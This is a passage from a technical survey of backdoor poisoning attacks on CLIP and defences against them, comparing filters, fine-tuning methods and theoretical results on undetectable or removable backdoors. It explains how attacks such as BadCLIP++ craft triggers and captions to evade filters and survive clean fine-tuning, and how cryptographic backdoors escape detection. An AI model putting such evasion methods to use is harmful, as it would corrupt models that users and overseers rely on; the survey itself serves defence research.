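In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published results for both kinds of defence against BadCLIP. The table lists them in per cent, from the highest attack success rate to the lowest.

| Defence | Kind | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.85 | 58.60 |
| CleanCLIP | fine-tuning | 89.60 | 53.98 |
| CASCADE, first stage only | filter | 89.27 | 28.46 |
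| RoCLIP | changed matching in training | 47.20 | 49.18 |
| CleanerCLIP | fine-tuning | 17.85 | 51.29 |
| DAO | filter | 11.62 | 54.61 |
| InverTune | fine-tuning | 0.49 | 56.52 |
| CASCADE | filter | 0.26 | 57.41 |

The two strongest defences are a fine-tuning method and a filter, as are the two weakest, so the ranking doesn't follow the division between filters and representation-level defences. InverTune probably does well because it targets the neurons that respond to the backdoor, and so doesn't rely on the trigger being fragile. CASCADE's second stage compares captions with one another, and an optimised image patch doesn't hide the captions.

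The exact order is less reliable because these results don't all come from one controlled experiment. CleanerCLIP's accuracy and attack success rate match Xun and colleagues' published figures to two decimal places for all six attacks that the two papers share. CleanCLIP's figures for BadCLIP, the ordinary patch and the blended trigger match those in the BadCLIP++ paper, which used 100,000 clean pairs for fine-tuning, while Xun and colleagues used 500,000. The 72-point gap between CleanCLIP and CleanerCLIP therefore probably reflects differences in both clean data and method. When Xun and colleagues gave both methods the same data, the gap was 52 points.

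The detection scores also match the final results poorly. Against BadCLIP, DAO had a slightly higher AUROC than CASCADE (0.942 compared with 0.936) and a lower false positive rate at full recall (8.7% compared with 15.4%), but the attack success rate after DAO was more than 40 times as high. DAO's scores in this paper were already doubtful for other attacks.

CASCADE's first stage checks for a mismatch between image and caption, and BadCLIP's trigger reduces that mismatch by moving the image towards banana captions. The trigger reduces it less for some images than others, since 96.5% of the 100 pairs with the largest mismatch were still poisoned. But many poisoned pairs evidently passed as benign, which would explain the 89.27%.

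The second stage's reduction of the success rate to 0.26% is harder to explain. According to the published procedure, CASCADE trains on every pair the first stage accepts, plus those the second stage clears. The second stage never re-examines an accepted pair, so any poisoned pairs in the smaller training set should also be in the larger one. Adding benign pairs shouldn't weaken the backdoor much, because its strength depends mainly on the number of poisoned pairs. Chen and colleagues may have trained the first-stage model on a different selection of pairs from the one their procedure implies. Until someone resolves this, CASCADE's result against BadCLIP needs independent confirmation.

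### What BadCLIP++ adds

BadCLIP's captions describe only the target, so a filter can still detect that they don't match the rest of the image. BadCLIP++, from February 2026, is designed to both evade filters and survive fine-tuning. Its trigger is a black-and-white pattern like a QR code that covers about 0.5% of the image and appears in a random place.

The attacker keeps each original caption and inserts a phrase about the target at a random position. The caption of a deer photo might become "a deer a ripe banana in the snow". The caption still partly describes the image, but its link to the target is weaker. To compensate, the attacker picks images whose mixed captions have an average embedding close to that of ordinary banana captions. The attacker also optimises the trigger so that the embeddings of all triggered images lie close together, with an average near that of real banana photos.

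An attacker who controls training can add two more losses. One pulls each poisoned image towards its own caption, and the other penalises changes to the weights that matter most for ordinary inputs. Liang and colleagues poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 pairs (0.3%) and tested the components one after another. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Version | No defence | Contrastive fine-tuning | CleanCLIP |
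|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 98.8 | 92.5 | 89.6 |
| BadCLIP with mixed captions | 63.2 | 51.4 | 24.0 |
| BadCLIP++, poisoned data only | 98.9 | 93.4 | 81.1 |
| with the image-caption loss | 99.99 | 97.3 | 99.98 |
| with both extra losses | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.98 |

The mixed captions lowered BadCLIP's success rate by 36 points without a defence and by 66 points after CleanCLIP. The better trigger and the choice of images recovered most of this loss. However, an attacker who can only poison data still does slightly worse against CleanCLIP with BadCLIP++ than with BadCLIP, and the near-perfect results require control of the training.

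The strongest version of BadCLIP++ adds extra losses during training, so it requires an attacker who controls the training and publishes the finished model. A defender who downloads that model usually has no dataset to filter. If the defender has the dataset and runs the training, the attacker can't add the extra losses. No single defender therefore has to choose between filtering out BadCLIP++'s poisoned pairs and fine-tuning away its strongest version.

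### The nineteen defences

The abstract of BadCLIP++ reports an attack success rate above 99.90% under nineteen defences, but the paper's results don't support this. Eleven of the defences are detection methods, which have no attack success rate. Three of these are filters, three inspect a finished model, and five check inputs when the model is in use. Of the other eight defences, only four left the rate above 99.90%.

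Those eight all change the model. The first four in the table fine-tune it on clean pairs. ABL and UBT look for suspicious pairs and try to remove their influence, while RoCLIP and SafeCLIP change which images and captions the model learns to match. TSC is new here. It retrains the model in two stages to make its predictions consistent across different views. All values are percentages.

| Defence | ASR, ordinary patch | ASR, BadCLIP | ASR, BadCLIP++ | Clean accuracy with BadCLIP++ |
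|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive fine-tuning | 64.5 | 92.5 | 99.99 | 54.1 |
| CleanCLIP | 17.1 | 89.6 | 99.98 | 54.5 |
| CleanerCLIP | 38.8 | 1.6 | 96.3 | 53.2 |
| TSC | 93.9 | 96.6 | 99.99 | 55.5 |
| ABL | 96.6 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 45.6 |
| UBT | 0.0 | 0.02 | 98.7 | 57.2 |
| RoCLIP | 91.1 | 90.1 | 97.1 | 57.0 |
| SafeCLIP | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 15.2 |

TSC, ABL and RoCLIP barely weakened the ordinary patch, so we can learn little about the BadCLIP++ trigger from their failure against it. The results for CleanCLIP, CleanerCLIP and UBT are more informative. CleanerCLIP and UBT almost eliminated BadCLIP, but BadCLIP++ still succeeded more than 96% of the time against both.

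SafeCLIP stopped BadCLIP++, cutting the attack's success rate to 0.4%. Liang and colleagues dismiss SafeCLIP as unusable because accuracy fell to 15.2%, but accuracy with SafeCLIP was only 20.9% even on clean data. Models lost little accuracy when SafeCLIP's developers trained them from scratch, so the low accuracy here may come from applying it to an already trained model. The low accuracy also makes the 0.4% weak evidence for SafeCLIP, because almost any procedure that damages a model this badly could also remove a backdoor.

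The next table shows the percentage of poisoned pairs that each of the three filters caught, and how many of the 1,500 poisoned pairs in BadCLIP++ would remain. VDC checks whether each caption fits its image by putting five questions about the pair to a multimodal language model. PSBD measures how much a model's predictions change when random parts of the network are switched off.

| Filter | Ordinary patch | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ | Clean pairs flagged with BadCLIP++ | Poisoned pairs left |
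|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAO | 78.3 | 72.8 | 68.4 | not reported | 474 |
| VDC | 89.2 | 64.4 | 58.2 | 29.4 | 627 |
| PSBD | 94.2 | 92.8 | 0.3 | 50.4 | about 1,495 |

Several hundred poisoned pairs are enough to create a backdoor when the captions are simple templates. Mixed captions give a weaker signal, and Liang and colleagues didn't retrain a model on the filtered data, so it is unclear whether this backdoor would survive filtering.

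PSBD's score does separate poisoned pairs from clean ones, but in the opposite direction from the one the filter is designed for. PSBD flagged half of the clean pairs and almost none of the poisoned ones, so flagging the other half of the data would have caught 99.7% of the poison. The paper interprets this result as a sign that the two groups are indistinguishable, but in that case PSBD should have flagged about half of the poisoned pairs too. A defender still wouldn't know in advance which half to remove, and would lose half of the dataset.

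### Can clean fine-tuning strengthen a backdoor?

Liang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why BadCLIP++ persists. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ be the loss on triggered images paired with target captions, so that a lower value means a stronger backdoor. A step of clean fine-tuning with learning rate η changes this loss by at most

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}\le-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{bd}},g_{\text{clean}}\rangle+\tfrac12\,\kappa\,\eta^2\lVert g_{\text{clean}}\rVert^2$$

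Here $g_{\text{bd}}$ and $g_{\text{clean}}$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss, and κ bounds the curvature of the backdoor loss. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the first term is negative and, for small enough η, outweighs the second. Clean fine-tuning then leaves the backdoor as strong as before or strengthens it.

The argument for why the gradients should agree starts in the embedding space. Clean training pulls banana photos away from other images, in a direction u. The backdoor loss pulls triggered images away from the same other images, in the direction u + Δ, where Δ is the gap between the average triggered image and the average banana photo. If u has length m, then

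$$\langle u,u+\Delta\rangle\ge m\,(m-\lVert\Delta\rVert)$$

In an invented example with m = 0.8, a gap of 0.2 makes the right-hand side 0.48, so the two pulls agree. A gap of 1.0 makes the right-hand side −0.16, so they may conflict. Moving triggered images next to real banana images makes the gap small, and BadCLIP uses the same principle.

But fine-tuning changes embeddings only through the weights, which may move them easily in some directions and hardly at all in others. The proof therefore needs the stronger condition that m is larger than the gap multiplied by a condition number, which measures this unevenness. If that number were 100, the gap in the example would have to be below 0.008. Liang and colleagues don't give the condition number's value.

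For BadCLIP++, the cosine between the gradients of the clean fine-tuning loss and the backdoor loss averaged 0.035 and was positive in 75% of batches. After clean fine-tuning, it averaged 0.045 and was positive in 92%. The tendency is consistent, but a cosine of 0.035 corresponds to an angle of 88 degrees, so the gradients are almost perpendicular. Clean fine-tuning therefore barely changes the backdoor loss, at least at first.

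For BadCLIP the average cosine was −0.001, and the attack still succeeded 89.6% of the time after CleanCLIP. A backdoor evidently survives clean fine-tuning as long as the clean data don't counteract it, even if they don't reinforce it, as the 2024 paper proposed.

The guarantee also seems too narrow for the experiments. Liang and colleagues estimate the largest curvature of the backdoor loss at 160,000. If the two gradients have the same length, a cosine of 0.035 guarantees no loss of backdoor strength only for learning rates below about 0.0000004. The fine-tuning defences used a rate about ten times as high, 0.0000045, and an optimiser that rescales each step. The theorem covers only the contrastive loss, whereas CleanCLIP and CleanerCLIP add other losses and InverTune is designed to counteract a reconstructed trigger. The proof therefore doesn't show that BadCLIP++ would survive any of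 these defences.

### Untuned defences and later tests

BadCLIP++ achieved its near-perfect results against fine-tuning defences that nobody had adjusted to counter it. Liang and colleagues list one fixed configuration for each method. CleanerCLIP used 200 altered captions in each pass, although its developers needed at least ten times as many against BadCLIP. All the fine-tuning methods used the same low learning rate. A higher rate made CleanCLIP much more effective against Singh and colleagues' striped patch, though it reduced the model's accuracy somewhat. It might also weaken BadCLIP++.

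The filters also had unfavourable or unclear settings. Liang and colleagues describe testing DAO on up to 2,048 validation images with patches in the centre, whereas BadCLIP++ puts its trigger in random places. They used 64 neighbours, while Huang and colleagues used 16 in their main tests. The 68.4% figure may therefore be a poor estimate of how many poisoned training pairs DAO would find.

InverTune and CASCADE, which had the lowest attack success rates against BadCLIP, are not among the nineteen defences. Chen and colleagues published CASCADE six months after BadCLIP++ but, of the two attacks, tested it only against BadCLIP. Mixed captions could be a problem for both of CASCADE's stages, because they fit the image better than a pure banana caption does and resemble one another less, since each keeps its original words. CASCADE's adaptive test varied the captions, but every caption described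 only the target.

TraceGuard did face BadCLIP++, but it failed at low poisoning rates, and the attack needs only 0.3%.

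## Whether a backdoor can always be told from a natural feature

A model can also learn a backdoor that nobody is known to have planted. Huang and colleagues found 798 birthday-cake pictures in unpoisoned CC3M that all have the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". A planted backdoor can work with about a tenth as many pairs.

To test whether models had learned the cake as a trigger, Huang and colleagues searched for a mask and a pattern that move any image towards this caption, much as InverTune reconstructs a trigger. The pattern from their own CC3M model redirected 92.4% of ImageNet test images, and the pattern from a public model trained on CC12M by OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, redirected 98.9%. Such a search can also fool a clean model, so they repeated it with "a photo of great white shark" as the target. Two attempts produced patterns that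 worked on 45% and 13% of images.

The comparison favours the cake because the search for its trigger started from a real cake picture, while the search for the shark's started from random values. The recovered pattern also looks like a cake. Answering "birthday cake" when someone pastes a cake over a dog is partly right, unlike answering "banana" because of a checkerboard.

### Triggers made of ordinary objects

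Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can separate a trigger from an ordinary feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. In one ImageNet example, they pasted computer-generated hats on pictures of cats without changing the labels, and the trained classifier was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared. In the other, they left the training data unchanged. A classifier trained on ImageNet already learns to predict "tennis ball" when a small ball appears, so an attacker only has to add a ball to a test image.

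A hat or a ball that correlates with a class affects the classifier in the same way as an artificial patch. They differ only in how the correlation got into the data, which the dataset doesn't record. A filter therefore can't determine whether an attacker added hats to the cat photos or many people photograph their cats in hats.

Fine-tuning on clean data might treat the two cases differently. Clean data contain many pictures of people in hats, and their captions contradict the rule that a hat means a cat. No clean picture contradicts the rule for an artificial patch, so an attacker who switches to a natural object may escape filters but make the backdoor easier to remove by fine-tuning. A correlation that was already in the data doesn't have this weakness. A random sample of 100,000 pairs from Huang and colleagues' copy of CC3M would include about 35 of the cake pictures, so a defender who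 used it as clean data would keep training the model on them.

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by their assumptions. Spectral signatures and similar filters assume that poisoned examples separate from clean ones in a model's features, but Qi and colleagues' attacks prevent this separation. Some other defences assume that the trigger is small, but a trigger such as a hat can be large. Others assume that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones, which is false for some clean-label poisons. Certified defences train several models on different parts of the data and combine their votes, so that a few poisoned examples can't change the result. They assume that every feature the model needs appears in more examples than the attacker can alter, but many useful features are rare.

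### The strongest feature in the data

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains cat ears". Let $g_\phi(k)$ be a model's average output on images with feature φ when exactly k training examples have that feature. (The output is a score for how confidently the model gives the image's label.) The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

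$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

If p training examples contain the trigger, the assumption is that for some fraction α and some margin δ above zero,

$$s_{\text{trigger}}(\alpha p)\ge\delta+s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

for every other feature φ that also appears in p examples. An effective backdoor has to raise the output a great deal between no poisoned examples and p of them, so its strength must be high somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the weaker one.

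That last step is open to doubt. Khaddaj and colleagues themselves give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because accuracy on that breed rises quickly as photos are added. A defender who removed those photos would lose accuracy and leave the attacker's trigger in place.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by training 100,000 classifiers, each on a random half of the data. They used these to estimate how much each training image affects the output on every other image, then searched for groups of images that strongly raise one another's outputs. They removed the highest-scoring 10% of the data, or 20% in one test, and retrained. Accuracy on triggered images, which had been as low as 11%, was then between 83% and 85% for all eight attacks, four of them clean-label. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

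One of the eight attacks at first violated the assumption. With 5% of the images poisoned, even half of the dataset contained enough poison for a model to learn the backdoor completely, so adding one more poisoned example made no difference and the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. Strength then separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.61. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on 30% of the data instead, the AUROC rose to 0.99. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate would have to guess how much of the data to train on.

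The method in this form needs far too much compute to be practical for CLIP. Huang and colleagues took about 100 GPU-hours to train one model on CC3M, so training 100,000 models on half the data would take about 5 million GPU-hours. The method would probably flag the birthday cakes whether or not an attacker planted them, because it measures influence on the model. The defender would still have to decide whether that influence is harmful.

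### When filtering and robust training are equivalent

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines triggers as functions, called patches, that change an input without changing its true label. A deer with a checkerboard in the corner of the image is still a deer, so a model that changes its answer has made a mistake, regardless of where the rule it follows came from. This definition works well for classifiers with one right label per image, but CLIP has no single right caption for an image of a dog with a cake pasted over it, so the definition doesn't settle whether a changed answer is a mistake.

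They also show that, in their framework, an attacker can plant a backdoor exactly when the set of classifiers has a memorisation capacity above zero on the inputs that valid patches produce. The capacity is at least k if the set can learn arbitrary answers on k separate groups of unusual inputs while still classifying all ordinary data correctly. The attacker can then plant k backdoors with different triggers at once, a result that *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates.

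Suppose a linear classifier takes 1,000 numbers as input, but all real data vary in only 50 directions. The capacity is then at least 950, because a trigger can point in any of the unused directions, and the clean data do not determine how the classifier should respond to it. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs does not grow with the amount of clean data, which agrees with what Carlini and Terzis found for CLIP.

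Manoj and Blum's result on filtering uses a robust loss, which counts an example as wrong if any allowed patch can make the classifier give the wrong label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}(h,S)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\left[\sup_{\text{patch}\in\mathcal{F}}\mathbf{1}\{h(\text{patch}(x))\ne y\}\right]$$

Here h is the classifier, S the dataset and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of allowed patches. They prove that an algorithm for filtering the poisoned data can be turned into one for learning a robust classifier, and vice versa. Given a good filter, the defender minimises the robust loss on the remaining data. Intuitively, the reverse works because a robust classifier still labels a patched image of a deer "deer", and the mismatch with the poisoned label "banana" lets the defender identify the example.

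The equivalence depends on several conditions:

1. The defender knows the set $\mathcal{F}$ of patches that the attacker might use, though not which one.
2. Some classifier in the set under consideration labels all clean data correctly.
3. The robust losses of these classifiers have finite complexity, and the defender has enough clean examples for that complexity.
4. At most a third of the data is poisoned when going from filtering to robust training, and at most a sixth in the other direction.
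5. The poisoned labels are false.

The two problems are then equivalent in how much data they need, and also in computing time if the defender can minimise the robust loss efficiently. This is possible for some linear classifiers but is often intractable.

Huang and colleagues cite this result in support of filtering and call its assumptions mild. The limit on poisoning is mild, since attacks on CLIP need to poison far less than a sixth of the data. But Huang and colleagues assume that their defender knows nothing about the trigger, which conflicts with the first condition. Web captions violate the second condition, because no model could correctly match a placeholder picture to its old caption. Clean-label poisons violate the fifth. Manoj and Blum also follow filtering with robust training, whereas Huang and colleagues retrain normally.

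The theorem counts against any claim that changing the training is stronger in principle than filtering, because within this framework a training method that resisted every allowed trigger would also provide a filter. It doesn't show that a filter for CLIP can do whatever a representation-level defence can. CleanCLIP and the other fine-tuning methods fall outside the framework, since they use trusted data and don't have to learn from the poisoned set.

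### Backdoors that leave no spectral signature

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, asks whether a backdoor must be detectable in how a model's loss responds to its input. If changing a few pixels can change the prediction, the loss should curve sharply as those pixels change. The input Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the input, measures this curvature. Its leading eigenvector is the direction of strongest curvature, and in some of Granziol's backdoored networks the trigger was visible in it.

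The analysis uses kernel ridge regression, which predicts a value for a new input from its similarity to each training example. That similarity is the kernel k. Suppose the attacker adds m nearly identical poisoned examples at a point ζ, all with the target value $y_t$, to a dataset of n examples. For a triggered test input $x_0$, the prediction shifts by

$$\Delta f(x_0)=k(x_0,\zeta)\,y_t\,\frac{m}{n\lambda+k(\zeta,\zeta)\,m}$$

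where λ controls how strongly the regression favours simple functions. The effect grows with m at first and then levels off. With a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off over a length ℓ, the curvature that the poison adds is

$$\Lambda=\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,\left(\Delta f(x_0)\right)^2$$

Here r is the distance between the triggered test input and the poisoned examples. If r is much smaller than ℓ, which Granziol calls the near-clone regime, the attack works well but the curvature almost vanishes. This is because the prediction has a bump around the poisoned examples that is high but nearly flat at the top.

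For example, let ℓ, nλ and $y_t$ all be 1, and let the attacker add nine examples. At r = 1, the prediction shifts by 0.55 and the curvature is 0.30. At r = 0.1, the shift is larger, 0.90, and the curvature is only 0.008. If ordinary images had a curvature of 0.05, the stronger attack would be the hidden one. (The formula leaves out a second part of the Hessian, which is negligible only when the model fits the label used to compute the loss.)

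"Spectrally undetectable" in this paper therefore means undetectable in the curvature with respect to the input. In Granziol's CIFAR-10 test, the trigger reduced the distance between the target class and the average features of the other nine classes from 5.1–6.2 to 1.1–1.8, and also made the features more tightly packed. A filter that examines features could still detect such a group of poisoned examples, even if the curvature looked normal.

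### Penalising input gradients

Granziol's defence penalises the model for being sensitive to its input. With L for the ordinary loss and κ for the strength of the penalty, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[L]+\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla_xL\rVert^2$$

In the kernel model, this adds a matrix κG to the equations that determine the fit. With K for the matrix of similarities between training examples, the effective number of parameters is

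$$\mathrm{df}(\kappa)=\operatorname{tr}\left[K(K+\lambda I+\kappa G)^{-1}\right]$$

As κ rises, this number falls and the error on the training data grows. The model becomes less flexible, which weakens the backdoor but also makes the model fit benign data less closely.

Granziol also says that the penalty works like a larger ℓ and so makes the near-clone regime harder to reach. This seems backwards, because a larger ℓ makes r smaller in comparison. A better explanation may be that a larger ℓ makes clean images count as similar to triggered ones, so the clean images' correct labels counteract the poison.

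The table shows results for deep networks after 90 and 450 passes over training data in which 2% of the images were poisoned. Clean accuracy and attack success rate are percentages.

| Penalty κ | Accuracy, 90 passes | ASR, 90 passes | Accuracy, 450 passes | ASR, 450 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9 | 82.1 | 84.2 | 88.2 |
| 30,000 | 79.2 | 72.0 | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| 100,000 | 75.2 | 6.6 | 79.1 | 70.7 |

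The strongest penalty nearly stopped the attack after 90 passes, but longer training restored much of the backdoor along with the accuracy. Granziol writes that longer training improves the trade-off, but the evidence is mixed. At an attack success rate of 82%, the longer run was 1.4 points more accurate, but at about 71% it had no advantage. The paper also concludes that no defence can eliminate poisoning without giving up some expressive power. But the proof covers only this penalty, and a filter that found every poisoned example would remove the backdoor without limiting the model.

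### How closely the kernel model resembles CLIP

In CLIP, as in the kernel model, poisoned images form a tight cluster, and adding more poisoned pairs has less and less effect once the backdoor is strong.

Kernel regression differs greatly from CLIP training, however. It fits each example to a fixed value with a squared loss, while CLIP compares each pair with the others in its batch and trains two encoders together. A fixed kernel also can't learn new features, whereas CLIP acquires a backdoor by learning to recognise the trigger. The formula for Δf predicts that a small attack weakens as n grows, unless λ shrinks in proportion, but Carlini and Terzis saw hardly any such weakening in CLIP. Granziol's experiments use only image classifiers and linear models.

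A penalty on input gradients could still be worth trying in CLIP. It has much the same aim as CleanCLIP's self-supervised loss, but it would not depend on choosing distortions that resemble the trigger. The kernel analysis can't be used to predict how much accuracy CLIP would lose as a result.

An experiment on CLIP gives direct evidence that hiding a backdoor from one measurement need not hide it from another. Huang and colleagues simulated an attacker who controls training and adds the poisoned images' outlier score to the loss, so that the images' neighbourhoods look natural. The patch attack still succeeded every time, but DAO's AUROC rose from 0.9986 to 1. Their explanation is that a poisoned image can blend in with one set of neighbours but not with every random batch. The attacker was also unusually restricted, because the trigger remained an ordinary patch.

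### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable in a much stronger sense. They give two constructions in which the attacker is a company that trains the model for a client.

One kind of backdoor adds a digital signature check to an existing classifier. The check treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the attacker chooses the classifier's answer. Otherwise, the classifier behaves normally. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. An expert who examined the code might still notice the signature check.

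The other construction remains undetectable even to someone who inspects all the weights and training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple kind of network whose first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the client's data but draws those numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

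Filtering the training data cannot stop this attack, because every example can be clean. But the theorem does not show that poisoned pairs are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through data poisoning would usually not meet their definition of undetectable, because spectral methods can find them. They also do not prove that an attacker can hide a backdoor this well in a network like CLIP, where training changes every layer.

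Their results also limit fine-tuning as a defence. They show how to convert any neural network into one of similar size that computes the same function but doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever the loss. Applying this conversion to the signature construction preserves the backdoor through any amount of ordinary fine-tuning. However, a defender would surely notice that the weights never changed and could refuse the model. Whether the backdoor in random features can be made to survive fine-tuning is an open problem.

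Checking each input when the model is in use may be easier than inspecting the model. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a defender who has the model and one input and must decide whether that input triggers a backdoor. The attacker may change the model's answers on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs, and must make the backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger. Without the random trigger, the original and the backdoored model could swap roles, so the defender would have no basis for calling either one the original. This is close to Khaddaj and colleagues' point about features.

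With unlimited computing, the defender's best chance of being right is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right)$$

where VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the available models can label in every possible way. Detection is therefore reliable if the backdoor affects far fewer than one in VC ordinary inputs. The defender learns to predict the answer from small random samples of the model's own behaviour, takes a majority vote over many samples, and compares the result with what the model says about the suspect input. For a rich enough class of models, though, Christiano and colleagues prove under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient method succeeds. The result concerns neither filtering nor regularisation, since the defender leaves both the data and the model unchanged.

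### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to hand-washing, which removes germs nobody can see. Their methods replace the suspect model's answer with one that hardly depends on what the attacker did.

Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of one number, 2x + 1, and the attacker has changed the model's answer at x = 5 from 11 to 100. Instead of querying the model at x = 5, the defender queries it at two random points, say 1 and 3, and gets 3 and 7. The line through these answers gives 11 at x = 5. Occasionally one of the two points may be corrupted too, so the defender repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median. The defender never learns whether x = 5 was a trigger.

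With many input dimensions, the defender draws two random points that lie on a line with the suspect input. Each point on its own follows the ordinary distribution of inputs, where the model is known to be accurate, so an attacker can't corrupt many such points without lowering the model's measured accuracy. Randomised smoothing, which averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the suspect input, lacks this advantage because an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the whole neighbourhood of that input.

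For another family of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, the defender can produce an entire clean model. The defender uses the suspect model only to identify which components of the function matter, then re-estimates their weights from trusted examples. The new model is essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. Fine-tuning methods such as CleanCLIP and PAR do not guarantee this, because they start from the attacker's weights and the result may depend on them.

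These proofs replace assumptions about the attack with assumptions about the correct answers, which must be close to a linear function, a polynomial or a member of that special family. The linear method also requires inputs spread evenly over a known region. Because it magnifies errors, it can guarantee an answer within δ only if the model is usually accurate to within δ/(20n), where n is the number of input dimensions. A 224 × 224 colour image has about 150,000 dimensions, so the model would have to be about 3 million times as accurate as the answer the defender wants. The relation between pixels and captions is also far from linear. The method supports the idea behind representation-level defences, that a defender can remove a backdoor without identifying it, but it gives no guarantee for any existing defence of CLIP.

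## What each defence costs and what the cost buys

A defence can take computing time, require clean data, discard training pairs and reduce accuracy. These drawbacks depend mainly on whether the defender has the training data or only a finished model. Someone who has only downloaded a model can't use a filter because they have no pairs to score.

### Computing time with the dataset

Chen and colleagues timed several defences on CC3M with four RTX 4090 graphics cards. CASCADE added 12 minutes to ordinary training. Training with RoCLIP, which searches for a similar caption for each image, took nearly 14 hours. SafeCLIP took more than 41 hours, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its heavy augmentation of about 75% of the data.

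CASCADE is fast because it runs each pair through existing pretrained models only once, whereas RoCLIP and SafeCLIP add work throughout training. Chen and colleagues trained their models on the filtered data for only ten passes. Training from scratch often takes 30 or more, so the gap in hours would probably be larger there.

DAO, the isolation detector, also scores pairs quickly. Huang and colleagues needed 15 minutes on four A100s, compared with 4.1 hours for ABL and 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation. But these times exclude training the model that supplies the embeddings. They estimate that training one model on CC3M takes about 100 GPU-hours, or 25 hours on four GPUs. DAO requires training a model before filtering and again after, so the whole procedure takes about 200 GPU-hours, including one GPU-hour for scoring.

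DAO is therefore slower than ABL once training is included. ABL used the losses from only the first ten of 30 passes, about a third of a training run, while DAO used a fully trained model. (ABL's speed is of little use on CLIP, where it detects poisoned pairs so poorly.)

A team can sometimes avoid the extra 100 GPU-hours or spread them over several models. If it has already trained a model on the suspect data, it can use that model as the detector. A team planning to train five models on the same dataset needs to filter it only once, which adds about 20 GPU-hours per model. SafeCLIP's extra work recurs for every model.

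### Computing time with a downloaded model

Fine-tuning takes little compute because it uses few pairs. CleanCLIP's original setting makes ten passes over 100,000 clean pairs, or 1 million pairs in total. Huang and colleagues used 100 GPU-hours for 30 passes over 2.3 million pairs, or 69 million in total. At that speed, CleanCLIP would need about 1.4 GPU-hours, or perhaps 3 with the distorted copies it must also embed.

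Measured running times are of the same order of magnitude. *GARD* (2026) introduces another method for repairing a downloaded model, using probes to find directions in the model that are sensitive to a backdoor. The paper compares the method's running time with those of three earlier methods.

| Method | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| CleanCLIP | 215 |
| PAR | 148 |
| InverTune | 93 |
| GARD | 43 |

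InverTune spends 74 of its 93 minutes computing the universal perturbation that helps identify the attacker's target. Reconstructing the trigger takes 11 minutes, and the final tuning takes just over one minute. A defender who already suspected a particular target might need only about 13 minutes.

CleanerCLIP is not in this comparison, and Xun and colleagues don't report its running time, but we can estimate how much computation it adds to CleanCLIP. In each pass over 500,000 pairs, CleanCLIP embeds a million images and a million captions, counting the distorted copies. CleanerCLIP alters between 50 and 3,000 captions. Altering 3,000 means embedding at most 3,000 more images and 6,000 more short captions, an increase of less than half a per cent. Parsing the captions and replacing words also takes time, but it should be minor for so few captions.

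Nearly all of CleanerCLIP's added computation is the fine-tuning that it shares with CleanCLIP. Kuniyilh and Machacy nevertheless rate CleanerCLIP's overhead as "Moderate to High" and CleanCLIP's as "Low", without giving any measurements. Their rating might be reasonable for a method that generated altered captions for an entire pretraining dataset, which is closer to how they describe CleanerCLIP than to how it works.

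### Clean data

Clean data may be the main expense of fine-tuning. CleanCLIP's original tests used 100,000 clean pairs, PAR's used 250,000 and CleanerCLIP's used 500,000. At five seconds per pair, a person would need about 139 hours to check 100,000 pairs and nearly 700 hours to check 500,000. They would also miss faint triggers, such as a slight warp in the image.

A defender can avoid most of this work by using a dataset that others have already curated. InverTune uses 50,000 images from ImageNet and *GARD* uses 20,000. These images don't need to show the attacker's target, which a defender usually doesn't know. When *GARD* left out all 20 images of the target class, BadCLIP's success rate after the defence was 0.03%, compared with 0.82% for the full set. Clean accuracy was one point lower, at 60.0%.

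DAO and CASCADE don't need clean pairs, though a defender who downloads the CLIP and captioning models for CASCADE has to trust whoever published them.

### Discarded data

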